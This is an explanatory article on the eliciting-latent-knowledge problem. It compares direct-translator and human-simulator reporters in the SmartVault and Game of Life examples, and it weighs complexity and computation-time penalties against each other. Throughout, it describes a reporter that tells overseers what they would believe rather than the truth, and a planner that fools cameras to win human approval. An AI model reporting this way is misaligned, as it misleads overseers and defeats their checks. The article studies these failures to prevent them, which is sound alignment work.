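# Regularisation as a way to learn a direct translator instead of a human simulator

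## Two models that give the same training answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A machine-learning model can represent facts about the world that its developers cannot observe, and the problem is to train it to report those facts truthfully when asked. Correct answers to train on are scarce because developers can mark an answer right or wrong only when they know the truth themselves, and they most want answers to questions where they don't know it.

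The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report described two ways a model could come to answer every training question correctly. It could translate what it represents into human terms, which would make it a direct translator, or it could work out what a human would say, which would make it a human simulator. The terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under several grades of oversight, uses them to explain what its training is meant to elicit from a model.

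One family of remedies is regularisation, which adds a term called a regulariser to the training loss to penalise some property of the model other than its errors. Researchers hope to find a property that human simulators have more of than direct translators do.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the system carries them out. Humans judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

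However, the footage can show a safe diamond when the real one is not safe, because some action sequences might swap the stone for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human sees a diamond and rates the outcome as good, so training pushes the system towards helping thieves tape photographs over the lens.

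More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system.

Their alternative starts from what the predictor must already have computed. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has left with it, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. Its *latent state*, meaning its internal values for a given input, therefore contains the information that the owner lacks. In the more formal version of the set-up, this state is a vector z. One part of the model infers z from the footage and the actions, and another part generates the later footage from z. Writers on this subject say that a model "knows" a fact when, roughly, some feature of its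 computation tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions.

The *reporter* is a second output head attached to the predictor. It takes z and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and returns an answer. Developers train it on scenes that humans can judge with confidence. For instance, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that anyone who studies the footage and the actions can tell what happened. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways a viewer is bound to notice. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly on these scenes will also do so on scenes that no human can follow.

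### Equal loss

Whether that hope is sound depends on what the reporter learns to do with z, and this calls for some picture of the predictor's insides. Christiano and colleagues use a *Bayes net*: a graph of variables in which arrows run into each variable from its "parents", the variables on which it directly depends, together with the probability of each variable's value given its parents. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

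P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the action sequence, infers a joint distribution over all the others, and reads the later footage off that distribution. In this simplified picture, a human viewer also reasons with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

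A *direct translator* computes the human's variables from the predictor's. To place the diamond it runs through the points in space, finds where the diamond is, sets the human variable to match, and answers from that. A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and then carries out the human's own inference on them. Write H(q, x) for the answer that a human gives to question q after studying footage and actions x, and x(z) for the footage and actions that z encodes. Then:

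direct translator: T(q, z) = the answer to q in the situation that z represents

human simulator: S(q, z) = H(q, x(z))

Humans wrote the training labels, so the labels are values of H. If the humans judged every training scene correctly, T and S both match every training label, and so give the same answers throughout the training set. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" at the end of each of four scenes.

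| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can the scene be in the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with it | The theft, then an empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view, then tapes a photograph over the lens | The theft, then a picture of a diamond | No | No | Yes |
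| A thief fakes the picture without a trace, then takes the diamond | A diamond throughout | No | Yes | No: a human would label it wrongly |

The top and bottom rows have the same footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a post on a contest it ran in early 2022, uses a pair of worlds like this to tell the reporters apart. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds because the observations are identical, but the direct translator can give different answers because the latent state differs.

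Errors in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. With perfect labels, the loss favours neither model, so something else about the training process determines which one the developers get.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when many distinct models perform equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. A pipeline that selects only for that performance chooses among these models arbitrarily. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition of underspecification on models that all have low training risk but make different predictions on data from another distribution. The two reporters fit that description. An engineer who suspects that an image classifier relies on the wrong feature can usually collect labelled pictures for which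 the candidate features would give different labels, but the SmartVault's owner can't label the scenes on which the reporters give different answers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. The paper models training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An answer counts as honest if the agent's own model of the world gives it the highest probability. The theorem concerns an evaluator whose feedback is correct on every training distribution but would be wrong on some other distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may output an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's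 labels, all of them accurate. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict the engineer's label" are both optimal policies on that data, but they give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, so the ambiguity arises even when the agent has no unfamiliar concepts to translate. But the theorem shows only what may happen, not how likely it is. It also assumes indifference between models that give the same training answers, an assumption that a regulariser is meant to make false.

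### Why a single counterexample counts as defeat

Christiano and colleagues study proposals through a game between two roles. A "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" describes a possible world in which it might fail, specifying how the predictor works inside, how the humans reason, and what the data contain. The builder then says what the intended reporter would look like in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could learn instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder must propose another strategy.

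In this game, the builder cannot defend a strategy by saying that the breaker's world is improbable, because the aim is a strategy that works however training shapes the predictor. A single case of failure shows that a strategy falls short. The aim is this demanding because a method that relies on humans' ability to catch a model's mistakes could stop working soon after models surpass humans in the relevant field, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Working on paper is also practical, since researchers can try many strategies in the time it takes to implement one.

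The breaker must also show a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question that the model understands and has the information to answer correctly. For example, a failure counts if the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it has computed that a convincing fake will replace the real one, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still there. A dispute over whether a chair with all its parts replaced is still the same chair would not count.

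Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no neural network is a tidy Bayes net, and they expect real predictors to be a mess of heuristics and different kinds of reasoning. They argue that Bayes net inference could plausibly be part of how a predictor works, and that it would be strange for a strategy to succeed on messy real systems but fail on this clean one. This is a fair reason to require a worst-case solution to pass the Bayes net test, but it doesn't show how often a real training run would go wrong. A penalty with a known counterexample could still produce a direct translator in most networks trained in practice, and only experiments can show whether it does.

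In 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest open to outsiders. It received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and grouped the main families of ideas by the counterexample it had found to each. The winning proposals got past the counterexamples already on the list, but that fell well short of solving the problem. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

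### Better labels

If labels come from someone who sees only the footage, the natural response is to find a better-informed labeller. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the scene herself. Suppose a human could think of a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases her plan on 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gives a wrong answer in training and is penalised, while the direct translator answers correctly.

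The breaker responds with a different bad reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net. This reporter in effect simulates a viewer patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities, including number 9, and it matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails when an attack depends on something missing from the human's net. Christiano and colleagues imagine an action sequence that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

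Labellers could learn more physics, and AI assistants could help them. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that proposals for keeping such assistants trustworthy work, for example by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a human to check. The labellers could then label more cases correctly, and a reporter limited to the humans' original understanding would start to make mistakes in training. The new obstacle is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any process that humans can follow. ARC's announcement of the contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes this as a gap between the kinds of understanding that gradient descent and human-comprehensible science can build with similar computing resources. Training a model to predict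 how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

This counterexample depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution use only a little more computation than training the untrustworthy system would. That limit can stop the assistants from teaching humans everything the predictor represents, which they might eventually do with unlimited computation. A bad reporter that reasons with the best understanding humans could reach within the limit will then match every label and still miss an attack that exploits what humans haven't been taught.

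A more speculative idea, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that lets humans predict the footage best. If the search succeeds, humans get the best net the available computation can find, even if ordinary science would not have reached it. But the best net for predicting pixels may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the footage well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room. She would have to work out how the new variables correspond to the old ones, which is the translation problem the reporter was meant to solve.

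These improvements help in practice. Each one enlarges the set of scenes where both reporters give the same true answer, so a deceptive plan has to be stranger to fall outside that set. In the worst case, something still does. The training data then contain no evidence against the bad reporter, and adding more examples of the same kind does not change that.

### Breaking the tie

If the answers can't separate the reporters, developers can look at how each reporter arrives at its answers: how many parameters it needs, how much computation it performs, which parts of the predictor it reads. A regulariser turns a measurement of this sort into part of what training minimises. Let θ stand for the reporter's parameters, L(θ) for its average loss on the training questions, R(θ) for the measured property, and λ for a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Training then minimises

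J(θ) = L(θ) + λR(θ)

Christiano and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their pseudocode. They let R depend on the question and the latent state as well as the parameters, so that it can reflect, for example, the time spent on a single answer. Averaging R over the training questions gives the R(θ) above.

For the direct translator T and the human simulator S, the difference in the objective is

J(T) − J(S) = [L(T) − L(S)] + λ[R(T) − R(S)]

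With perfect labels, the first bracket is zero, and the remaining term has the same sign as R(T) − R(S) for any positive λ. The reporter with the lower R therefore has the lower total, so even a very light penalty breaks an exact tie.

The size of λ also matters because too heavy a penalty can favour a reporter that has a low R but gives wrong answers. Suppose that both reporters have zero loss, with R(T) = 40 and R(S) = 60, and that a third reporter answers "Yes" to everything, with a loss of 0.5 and R = 1. (The numbers are invented.) At λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.4 for the translator, 0.6 for the simulator and 0.51 for the reporter that always says "Yes", so the translator has the lowest total. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 4, 6 and 0.6, so the reporter that always says "Yes" has the lowest.

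The third reporter also shows that training can produce reporters other than the translator and the human simulator. For the penalty to work, the translator needs a lower R than every reporter that matches the training answers and misleads elsewhere, including reporters no one has thought of. Many of the breaker's counterexamples are reporters of this kind, made by altering the human simulator just enough to lower its penalty. Comparing totals also only identifies the best reporter under J, which gradient descent may not reach.

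A training procedure's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it settle on one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The penalty λR is the part of that bias that developers write down. Another part, usually called *implicit bias*, comes from the optimiser, the network's architecture and the initial parameter values, and is present even when λ is zero. Christiano and colleagues give an example that involves the architecture. A good predictor of a world with people in it probably already contains a model of how people think. If the reporter shares parameters with the predictor, it can use that model, which makes simulating a human easier to learn than it would be from scratch, even though no term in the loss favours it.

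The two parts are not completely separate. Weight decay, which in its simplest form penalises the sum of the squared parameters, is a term in J. Early stopping, which halts training before the loss reaches its minimum, can favour simple solutions in much the same way without appearing in J. The distinction still matters when interpreting results. If a penalised run produces a direct translator, the penalty may be the cause, or the network may have learned one without it. Finding out which requires a second run with λ set to zero.

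## Penalising complexity

The first property that Christiano and colleagues propose to penalise is the reporter's complexity. A human simulator seems to need more information than a direct translator, so a penalty on the amount of information in the reporter might make training choose the translator. The argument has four premises:

1. A human simulator must contain a whole model of a human: every variable in the human's Bayes net, the probabilities that connect them, and a procedure for inferring the unseen variables from the footage.
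2. A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept is to be found in the predictor.
3. This dictionary of concepts is shorter than the model of the human.
4. The penalty is lower for the reporter with the shorter description.

To say whether the diamond is in the room, the human simulator must infer the answer from the footage. This requires it to encode that diamonds stay where people leave them, that thieves carry things away and that someone can cover a lens, along with how likely each of these is. The translator needs only a rule for finding the diamond among the predictor's variables, because the predictor has already computed what happens in the vault. Both reporters also have to interpret the question, which adds about the same complexity to each.

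A complexity penalty removes many bad reporters other than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention one that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it outputs "banana". Labels from other years are no evidence against this reporter, but its exception takes extra bits to specify, so they expect realistic regularisation to remove it. The human simulator is harder to remove because it is a coherent rule without such an exception.

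### Measuring complexity

The argument is easiest to state with *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something in a chosen language. For a reporter r and a programming language whose programs are strings of bits,

D(r) = the length of the shortest program that outputs r

A table of a million zeros has a small D because a short program can print it, but a table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table itself. If the description language can express any computation, D is the table's Kolmogorov complexity.

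Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes a reporter's description length by at most the length of an interpreter, because a programmer can keep the original program and attach an interpreter for it. This can change which of two reporters is shorter when their lengths are close, but if the gap between them keeps growing, it eventually becomes too large for the choice of language to reverse.

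No algorithm computes D in general, and gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the parameters. Christiano and colleagues therefore use the squared L2 norm in their pseudocode, which is the sum of the squared parameters, as in weight decay. They add that this is probably not the most realistic choice and would need care, for instance with the network's architecture.

The squared norm does have a connection with bits. Suppose an engineer writes down the weights one at a time, each rounded to the same precision, in a code that gives the shortest strings to values near zero. If the code is the best one for weights that follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², the total length is approximately

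ck + (θ₁² + … + θₖ²) / (2σ² ln 2) bits

where k is the number of weights and c depends on σ and on the precision. For a network of a given size, the squared norm therefore measures the length of one particular description, a plain list of the weights. A much shorter description may exist.

Two networks can also compute the same function and have different norms. If one multiplies a signal by 10 and later by 0.1, those two weights add 100.01 to the sum of squares. A network that multiplies by 1 both times gets the same result, but its weights add only 2. Repetition causes a more serious problem. A program can define a routine once and call it a thousand times, but a network without shared weights needs a separate copy for each use, and every copy adds to the norm. The translator that looks for the diamond applies the same test at every point in space, so without shared weights, weight decay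 could penalise it heavily even though its description is short.

Early stopping is an even more indirect proxy. It favours whatever reporter gradient descent reaches in a few steps from the initial weights. Whether that reporter has a short description depends on the network and those weights.

Christiano and colleagues don't choose between these measures, because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would try several definitions of complexity and several other penalties, train a reporter with each combination, and distrust any action for which even one reporter described tampering.

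### A fixed cost and a growing one

The counterexample challenges the premise that the dictionary is shorter than the model of the human. The simulator's description consists of the human's net, the inference procedure and instructions for extracting the footage from the latent state. Its length depends only on the human's net. The translator's description relates the human's net to the predictor's, so it can get longer as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit. If the predictor is large enough, the simulator has the shorter description and the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

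This assumes the footage stays easy to extract however large the predictor gets. The assumption is reasonable because the predictor already has an output that turns its latent state into footage.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate how the translator grows with a predictor that models the world as low-level physics and a reporter that must output the number of people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator has to specify which arrangements of bodies are people. If it uses molecules, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules are those bodies. Further layers of atoms and fields could each make the translator longer. The human simulator's description doesn't change, because a human counts the people on a screen the same way in every case.

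A calculation with invented numbers shows where the order flips. Let n be the number of variables in the predictor's net. Suppose the human's net takes 90 million bits to describe, and the inference procedure and the instructions for extracting footage take another 10 million. Suppose the translator needs 10 million bits whatever the predictor's size, plus one bit for every thousand of the predictor's variables. Then:

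D(S) = 100 million

D(T) = 10 million + 0.001n

The two are equal when 0.001n is 90 million, which is at n = 90 billion.

| Variables in the predictor's net | Direct translator (million bits) | Human simulator (million bits) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11 | 100 | Direct translator |
| 10 billion | 20 | 100 | Direct translator |
| 90 billion | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 1 trillion | 1,010 | 100 | Human simulator |

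The flip point depends on how fast the dictionary grows, but not on the weight λ. If the growing part were 100√n instead of 0.001n, the order would flip at 810 billion variables. If the dictionary stopped growing before it reached 100 million bits, the order would never flip. The counterexample therefore works at any growth rate, as long as the dictionary eventually becomes longer than the simulator.

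Christiano and colleagues say that the physics example isn't very realistic and couldn't continue for ever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They suspect that a suitable regulariser would pick out the translation fairly easily in such a case. They worry more about predictors whose internal concepts have no simple relation to human ones. Existing neural networks look complicated enough to them that translating even today's models may take a long description.

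They also expect the messiness of real networks to change the size at which a method fails. In their caricature, a method that works on clean Bayes nets with fewer than a billion parameters might keep working on a messy network with up to a trillion, because most of the network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. If so, a complexity penalty could produce direct translators for years and then stop as predictors grew, so success with small predictors would be weak evidence about large ones.

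### The Game of Life case

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison more precise by setting it in the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead.

The predictor in this example has learned these rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. When observations arrive, the predictor discards the histories that conflict with them and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

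The humans observe only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. An "Active" region, for example, grows and shrinks at random. On 10 per cent of steps it turns into a "Stable" one, and on 2 per cent it emits an object called D, which has a count of five and moves diagonally. At the level of cells, D is a glider. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes how a glider reappears one square to the right and one square down after four steps in empty space. The humans don't know about this pattern, but they know how D moves. If a D is at location (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.

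Every question is about the probability that a given object is at a given location and time. The direct translator has a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each object. It looks up the pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at that location and time. The human simulator works out the counts the humans would see in each history, applies their rules about objects to those counts, and reports the probability they would arrive at.

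The two reporters disagree when the counts are misleading. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, gives an example. In it, humans distinguish "still life", which doesn't change, from "soup", which changes unpredictably, and they build thick walls of still life to protect a glider whose path matters to them. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts to look like still life. The soup can get past the wall and deflect the glider while the humans believe the wall is intact. A human simulator would answer "still life", while a direct translator would answer "soup".

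To compare the lengths, Christiano and colleagues assume that it takes few bits to specify how to find a pattern in the grid, how to extract the counts, and how to check whether a human's account of events contains an object. That leaves the dictionary of patterns for the translator and the rules about objects for the simulator. Suppose there are m objects, and object i has a pattern of cᵢ cells. Then the lengths grow roughly as follows:

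translator: c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

simulator: g(c₁) + g(c₂) + … + g(cₘ), where g grows more slowly than the number of cells

A glider fits in a three-by-three square of cells, so nine bits can record it. A moving pattern that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take a million bits. The human's rule for the larger object would still be something like "it moves straight ahead at this speed, and active regions emit it this often", which is hardly longer than the rule for the glider. If the objects are large enough, the dictionary is longer than all the rules combined.

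The laws of this world take three lines to write, however many cells the objects have. The translator's length depends on how many of the predictor's variables make up one human object, so it can become very long while the laws the predictor has learned stay the same.

The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells only if the patterns have no description shorter than a list of their cells. A large pattern made of repeated parts has a shorter description. A program could also specify the glider as the smallest pattern that reappears one square away diagonally after four steps, then search for the cells. Description length doesn't count the time this search takes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the translator may become the more complicated reporter, and they assert the slower growth of the human's rules without deriving it. Both claims are plausible for large, irregular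 objects that people know only by their general behaviour.

### One reporter per question

Christiano and colleagues suggest fixing this by training a separate reporter for each narrow category of questions, such as which places contain diamonds, or even for one precise question. A translator for that question needs only a few entries from the dictionary, whereas the simulator, they argue, still needs the whole human model to answer even one question well. If developers had a single trustworthy reporter, they could then train a general reporter whose answers had to agree with it.

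In the invented example, suppose a translator for one question needs a hundredth of the original bits, so its length is 100,000 + 0.00001n. If the simulator still needs 100 million bits, the translator becomes longer than the simulator at about 10 trillion variables instead of 90 billion. This is a large improvement, but the translator still eventually becomes longer, because the few remaining entries can also lengthen as the predictor grows. In the Game of Life, a question about one object requires only one pattern, but a big enough pattern is longer than all the human's rules together.

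The improvement may also be smaller than this, because a narrow simulator doesn't need all of the human model. In a Bayes net, a variable has no effect on an answer if it is neither observed nor asked about and no path of arrows leads from it to a variable that is. A simulator that only has to judge whether the diamond is in the room can leave out every such variable. If this shrank the simulator to 10 million bits, the order would flip at 990 billion variables, which is eleven times the original figure instead of 111 times.

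### Reusing the predictor's model of people

So far, the simulator has had to describe a human from scratch. If it can reuse the predictor's model of people, it only has to specify where that model is, how to feed it the footage and the question, and how to read its answer.

Suppose those instructions take 1 million bits. In the invented example, the simulator is then shorter than the translator at every predictor size, including a billion variables, where the translator takes 11 million bits. The complexity penalty would then favour the simulator even if the predictor were not very large.

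*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* takes this further by considering a single system that learns both to model the world and to answer questions about it. The system must learn an accurate model of the world to give good answers. The paper argues that it must also learn the human's model, because the questions are in the human's terms. Simulating the human then requires learning very little more, since the system can generate observations from the accurate model and run the human's inference on them, while the intended translation must be learned in addition to both models.

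That argument assumes that a system can't understand a question without learning the human's whole way of reasoning. But a system may not need all the human's beliefs about how soup behaves to know what "soup" refers to. Undermining the complexity penalty only requires the weaker assumption that the predictor models people because people appear in its data.

Christiano and colleagues think that some reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. Developers could try to prevent it by giving the reporter its own parameters, but the reporter might then need much more training data, since sharing parameters is one thing that would help it learn quickly. Separate parameters might not prevent reuse anyway. If the predictor represents what a person in the scene will believe, that belief is part of the latent state, and any reporter with access to the latent state can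 use it. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that researchers who inspect a network by hand might look for a neuron that represents the diamond and find one that represents a human's belief in the diamond. The neuron's connections to other neurons might show which one they had found.

Christiano had treated reuse as the main example in his earlier writing, but in the 2021 report he and his colleagues set it aside as the easier problem. Even if developers stopped the reporter from using the predictor's model of people, the reporter could learn its own, and by the counterexample above, that could still be simpler than translating. Any method that prevents this must rely on something other than simplicity, and in most other respects a simulator with its own model behaves like one with a borrowed model. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the self-sufficient simulator to be harder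 to rule out, and they avoid techniques that work only against reuse. The self-sufficient simulator is also the more general counterexample, because it applies to predictors in any domain, including those whose data contain no people.

This ranking makes sense for someone looking for a method that works in the worst case, but reuse is the more immediate danger when training a real reporter with weight decay. Regularisation favours the self-sufficient simulator only when translation has become very long, while reuse could give the simulator an advantage with any predictor that models people well.

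### Whether the simulator's cost is fixed

In the comments on the 2021 report, one reader questioned the claim that the simulator's length stays constant. By this point in the argument, AI assistants have taught the human labellers as much as the computing budget allows. Developers who use more compute for the predictor can also use more for the assistants, so the labellers know more and a simulator of them needs a longer description.

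In the invented example, this would add a growing term to the simulator's length, making it 100 million + bn. If b is 0.0005, the simulator becomes shorter than the translator at 180 billion variables instead of 90 billion. If b is 0.001 or more, it never does. The objection applies only when the assistants improve the labels. If unaided people write the labels, a simulator of an unaided person reproduces those labels, and its length stays constant.

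One of the report's authors agreed that something like this applies to complexity, but gave two reasons for doubting that it makes the penalty work. First, there may be a fixed limit to the complexity of what humans can work out through science. The simulator's description would stop growing at that limit, while the translator's could keep growing. Second, the assistants would probably share parameters with the predictor, because a large separate set would add a lot to the cost of training. The predictor would then already contain most of the information the assistants use, so simulating the people they teach would take few extra bits. The author did not hold either view strongly. The limit is a conjecture about human understanding, and the second reason is another case of reuse. The counterexample is thus less secure against well-taught labellers than against unaided ones, unless the simulator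 can reuse what it needs from the predictor.

In a separate discussion, Christiano argued that a translator can be arbitrarily complex, but perhaps not arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. It might always be, say, 0.1 per cent as complex. If we count a predictor as knowing only the facts it uses to improve its predictions, then translating them should take no more complexity than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human's model. That would keep the translator practical to train, but it wouldn't make the penalty favour it, since 0.1 per cent of the predictor's growing complexity eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

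The author who answered the reader's objection thought penalising computation time was more promising than penalising complexity, because it seemed plausible that developers could keep making the training questions harder for a simulator to work out, but much less clear that they could keep making the human's model longer to describe.

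## Penalising computation

A human simulator has to work out from the footage what happened in the vault, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The translator should therefore be faster, and Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising or limiting the time a reporter takes to produce each answer.

In the pseudocode, the penalty R is the time the reporter takes to answer, measured by reading a clock before and after. This only works if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs, because otherwise training cannot make it faster. A clock reading also doesn't change smoothly with the parameters, so in practice developers would calculate the running time from the network's architecture and the input.

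### Reusing the predictor's inference

The counterexample to the complexity penalty seems at first to work here too. If the predictor's net has 10 trillion variables, the translator may need to look at many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even if it does little with each. A simulator whose running time didn't depend on the predictor's size would be faster once the predictor was large enough.

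However, the simulator's running time may also increase. If a better-informed operator labels the scenes, the simulator has to do the best inference it can in the human's net, which can be very slow because it has to work backwards from the footage to its causes. Each unknown multiplies the number of possible explanations, so forty yes-or-no unknowns allow more than a trillion.

Suppose the operator's plan combines five of the camera's hundred software vulnerabilities. A viewer who tried every combination of five would have to check about 75 million sets. If the predictor identified the plan's five vulnerabilities in order to forecast the footage, the translator can read them from the latent state.

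Let n be the number of variables in the predictor's net and t(n) the time the translator takes to read an answer from the latent state. Let e be the time the simulator takes to extract the footage, and I(n) the time it then needs for enough inference to match the training labels. The difference between the two penalties is

R(S) − R(T) = e + I(n) − t(n)

The time penalty favours the translator when this is positive. Under a complexity penalty, the translator can save at most the fixed length of the human's model by relying on the predictor. Under a time penalty it can save I(n), which may have no fixed limit. If developers with bigger computers train bigger predictors and set questions that need more inference, the saving grows with the predictor. The time penalty continues to favour the translator as long as I(n) grows at least as fast as t(n).

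The table gives an example with invented numbers. The translator reads one variable in every thousand and takes one step for each one it reads. The simulator takes a billion steps to extract the footage and, on easy training questions, another billion to do the inference. Hard training questions add one step for every hundred variables in the predictor's net, on the assumption that developers make the questions harder as the predictor grows.

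| Variables in the predictor's net | Direct translator (billion steps) | Simulator, easy questions (billion steps) | Simulator, hard questions (billion steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 2 | 102 |
| 100 trillion | 100 | 2 | 1,002 |

With easy questions, the simulator becomes the faster reporter at 2 trillion variables. With hard ones, it never does.

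### When inference is easy

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a training set like the one in the third column. If a reporter could do exact inference in the human's net, the simulator's running time would again be constant, and a large enough predictor would make translation slower than simulation.

Their Game of Life example shows how this could happen. To find an object, the translator must check every cell in the object's pattern, so its running time is proportional to the number of cells. The simulator checks possible accounts of events against the cell counts that humans see. Christiano and colleagues assume that if the objects were larger, each count would also cover a larger area, so the time for this check would grow more slowly than the number of cells. With large enough objects, the simulator is faster. But the comparison leaves out how many accounts the simulator has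 to check, which could be enormous even for a short list of objects. The example is therefore an argument against the time penalty only where the human's inference is easy.

They don't think exact inference is possible in general, because the real world contains inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Encryption is an extreme case. Suppose the operator writes a message, encrypts it and holds the result up to the camera. She can correctly label the question "What does the message say?" because she wrote it. A simulator that sees only the encrypted text would need an impossible amount of computation to recover the message.

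This doesn't help the translator, because the predictor can't recover the message either. The predictor can forecast footage of the encrypted text without decrypting it, so its latent state doesn't contain the message for the translator to look up. Both reporters get the question wrong, and they may take equally little time, since both can learn to stop processing encrypted text immediately.

A useful training question must therefore be hard enough that repeating the inference takes a lot of computation, but not so hard that the predictor can't make the inference. The inference must also have helped the predictor make its predictions. Even then, the penalty favours translation only if translation saves the most time. A simulator might save more by learning which explanations are worth checking, or by reading one hint from the latent state, such as which vulnerability the plan used, and reasoning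 from there as a human would.

The human simulator could also run faster by reusing the predictor's model of people. If a guard in the scene is watching the monitor, looking up his beliefs in that model might be as quick as looking up where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough speed advantage, and they leave finding one to further research. If they had to train a reporter on a real system at short notice, they would include scenes that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no general method for making such scenes and would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them.

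### How hard translation can be

The time penalty also depends on the translator's running time, t(n). If answering from the latent state could take unlimited computation even for a small predictor, no choice of training questions would guarantee the translator an advantage. Researchers who discussed the 2021 report disagreed about whether this time has a limit, and much of the disagreement was about what it means for a predictor to know something.

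One response set out three definitions of knowledge. Under the broadest, the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from its internal state. This definition is safe because a reporter that reveals too much is not dangerous, but it makes translation intractable. For example, if the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did so.

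A narrower definition counts a fact as known only if a short, fast program can get it from a full record of the predictor's computation. The program first outputs whether it can settle the question and, if so, outputs the answer. It must be right whenever it claims to have one. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the fact counts as known at level L when

K + log₂ T < L

For a program of six bits that runs for eight steps, the left side is 6 + 3 = 9. The definition is meant to separate a person with a book that explains a sorting algorithm from a person with an encrypted copy of the book. Both have the same information, but only the first can look up the algorithm when she needs it.

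The logarithm makes this separation weaker than it looks, because doubling the running time adds only as much to the penalty as one extra bit of program. If a translation takes a million bits to write down, L must be above a million for its results to count as known. A short program could then run for almost 2 to the power of a million steps, far more than it needs to try every possible 128-bit key and decrypt the book. According to a later response, the exact formula is not essential, and any measure that rises with both length and time would have the desired properties. A measure that gave more weight to running time would exclude the encrypted book. The program might still be very hard to find, even if it took little computation to run.

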